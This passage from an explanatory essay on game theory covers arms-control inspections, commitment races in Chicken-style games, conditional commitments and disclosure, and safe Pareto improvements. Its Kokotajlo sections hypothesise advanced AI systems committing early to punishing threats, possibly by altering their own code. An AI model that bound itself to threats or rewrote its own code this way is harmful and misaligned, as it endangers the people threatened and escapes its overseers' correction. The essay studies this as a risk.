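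The two rounds of talks on intermediate-range missiles come closest to a controlled comparison, because the weapons and the parties were the same. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and place, then realised it could not accept such inspections on its own territory. In the second round, it proposed access to a single production site, with a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one. Soviet leaders had meanwhile concluded that inspections would embarrass their military more than weaken it.

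In Iraq, inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the office that hid his weapons programmes. The same office protected him, and the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but still obstructed inspections, which American officials took as a sign of guilt. Coe and Vaynman believe that inspections could have satisfied the United States, and that war would have been avoided if inspections had not also endangered Saddam. Debs and Monteiro doubt that inspectors could ever have proved that Iraq had stopped.

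According to Coe and Vaynman, the arms races in these settings account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. This figure doesn't measure how much of that spending the trade-off caused, but the records show that officials in very different periods worried about it.

A neutral inspector who reported only whether a state had complied would avoid the problem, but both sides would have to trust the inspector. According to Vaynman's 2026 book, summarised in New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, uncertainty from political change within a country, such as a new leader, can make arms control possible.

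### Racing to commit

Early learning can also cause conflict through threats. In another version of Chicken, each driver gets 0 if both swerve. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. If neither swerves, they crash and each gets −10. If Ann sees Ben throw his steering wheel out of the window, she will get −1 if she swerves and −10 if she doesn't, so she swerves. If she throws hers out first and Ben sees it, he swerves.

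Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The Commitment Races problem* that players who care only about the consequences of their acts will want to commit themselves as soon as possible. The order in which they learn about each other matters, rather than clock time. If Ann finds out about Ben's commitment before she makes her own, she yields. To avoid this, she has to commit while she still knows little about him, and he has the same incentive.

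Suppose each driver must decide whether to commit by throwing out the steering wheel, without knowing what the other has decided. A driver who waits then sees whether the other has committed, and swerves if so. If both wait, they agree to swerve and keep their word. Let m be the chance that Ben has committed. Ann's average payoff is (1 − m) − 10m if she commits and −m if she waits, so committing is better when m is below 10 per cent. In the symmetric equilibrium, each driver commits 10 per cent of the time. They crash in one game out of 100, and each averages −0.1, although both would get 0 if they both waited.

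Commitments can also clash when both players are trying to be fair. Kokotajlo imagines two advanced AI systems that, before they meet, each resolve to punish bullies but define bullying differently. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the parties' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have gained.

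Suppose Ann and Ben have $100 to divide and Ben cannot use more than $50. The Nash solution gives each of them $50. Another rule, which gives each person the same fraction of the most they could have had, gives them two-thirds of it, about $67 for Ann and $33 for Ben. If Ann has committed to fight for $67 and Ben for $50, they fight over $17, although each would have accepted the other's rule rather than fight.

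### Do sensible players need to race?

Kokotajlo calls his claims vague and weakly held, and he does not claim that disaster is the likely outcome. One objection he answers is that intelligent players would foresee the danger and make wiser commitments. He replies that they would all benefit from learning more first, but each gains by committing before the others do, so they may commit before they are wise enough. Another objection is that people rarely carry out terrible threats. He replies that AI systems may find it easier to bind themselves, because they could alter their own code, and that their victims may find it harder to retaliate.

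Another objection is that a player with an updateless policy does not need to race. Ann could decide in advance to drive straight at anyone who has thrown out their steering wheel. Learning that Ben has thrown his out would then not make her yield, and if he foresees this, he will keep it. Ann can therefore take her time and learn whatever she likes.

This works only against drivers who learn her policy before they commit. She does better to yield if more than 10 per cent of drivers commit regardless of her policy, as in the earlier example of reckless drivers.

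The race may also just start earlier. Kokotajlo compares becoming updateless to making many commitments at once, and thinks players would feel pressure to become updateless before they had thought enough about game theory.

### Conditional commitments and disclosure

A commitment is less dangerous if it depends on what the other player has committed to do. According to *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021), this idea goes back at least to Thomas Schelling's 1956 work on bargaining. Nigel Howard studied it in the prisoner's dilemma in 1971, though he let only one player at a time respond to the other. In Chicken, Ann could commit to swerve if Ben has adopted the same rule, and to drive on otherwise. If both adopt this rule, both swerve. As with programs that read each other, the players must be able to see each other's commitments and must choose compatible rules. Conditional commitments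 alone would not settle the dispute over $17.

*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) applies the idea to secrets. In its example, Country 1 offers Country 2 a share of some territory, and Country 2 either accepts or goes to war. Country 1 does not know whether Country 2's army is strong. Inspectors could find out, but they would also discover the army's weak point, which Country 1 could then attack by surprise.

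Suppose a strong Country 2 wins a war 70 per cent of the time and a weak one 30 per cent, and war costs each side 0.1. A strong Country 2 needs a share of at least 0.6 to accept peace, and a weak one needs 0.2. If Country 1 thinks the army is 25 per cent likely to be strong, it expects to get 0.65 by offering 0.2 and 0.4 by offering 0.6. It therefore offers 0.2, and a strong Country 2 goes to war, which gives it 0.6 on average. A strong Country 2 gains nothing by admitting inspectors, because Country 1 would then offer only 0.6 and attack the weak point as well.

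Conditional disclosure solves this. Country 2 admits inspectors only if Country 1 has made a binding commitment to leave the weak point alone and to offer a strong Country 2 a share of 0.7. A strong Country 2 then gets 0.7 instead of 0.6, and Country 1 gets 0.3 instead of the 0.2 it would expect from war.

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a folk theorem for players with such devices. The players can reach any feasible payoffs, including efficient ones, that give each player, whatever her private information, at least as much as she could expect if the others punished her. Each device reveals its owner's private information only to players who have submitted the agreed devices, because punishing a player who submits anything else may work only if she doesn't learn that information.

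The theorem assumes that players can read each other's devices, that they cannot forge what they disclose, and that they start from the same beliefs. DiGiovanni and Clifton have AI systems in mind but say that current ones lack these abilities. They present the result as an upper limit on what cooperation could achieve. The theorem also allows many equilibria, and players who prefer different ones may still race to commit.

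### Making a clash less costly

If the parties cannot rule out a clash, they can try to make it less harmful. In Fearon's $100 example, they could agree that if their demands prove incompatible, they will toss a coin for the money instead of fighting. Each would still have an even chance of winning but would save the $20 cost of fighting. Game theorists call such a change a safe Pareto improvement if it leaves no party worse off, however the original game would have gone. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) considers how players could make such improvements through commitments that others can verify afterwards.

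The guarantee fails if players make bolder demands because a clash now does less harm. Suppose the drivers in Chicken fit bumpers that reduce each driver's loss in a crash from 10 to 2. If they behaved as before, neither could be worse off. But committing is now worthwhile whenever the other driver is less than 50 per cent likely to have committed. In the new symmetric equilibrium, each commits half of the time and they crash in a quarter of games. Each driver's average payoff falls from −0.1 to −0.5. The drivers would benefit from the bumpers only if they also bound themselves to drive as before.
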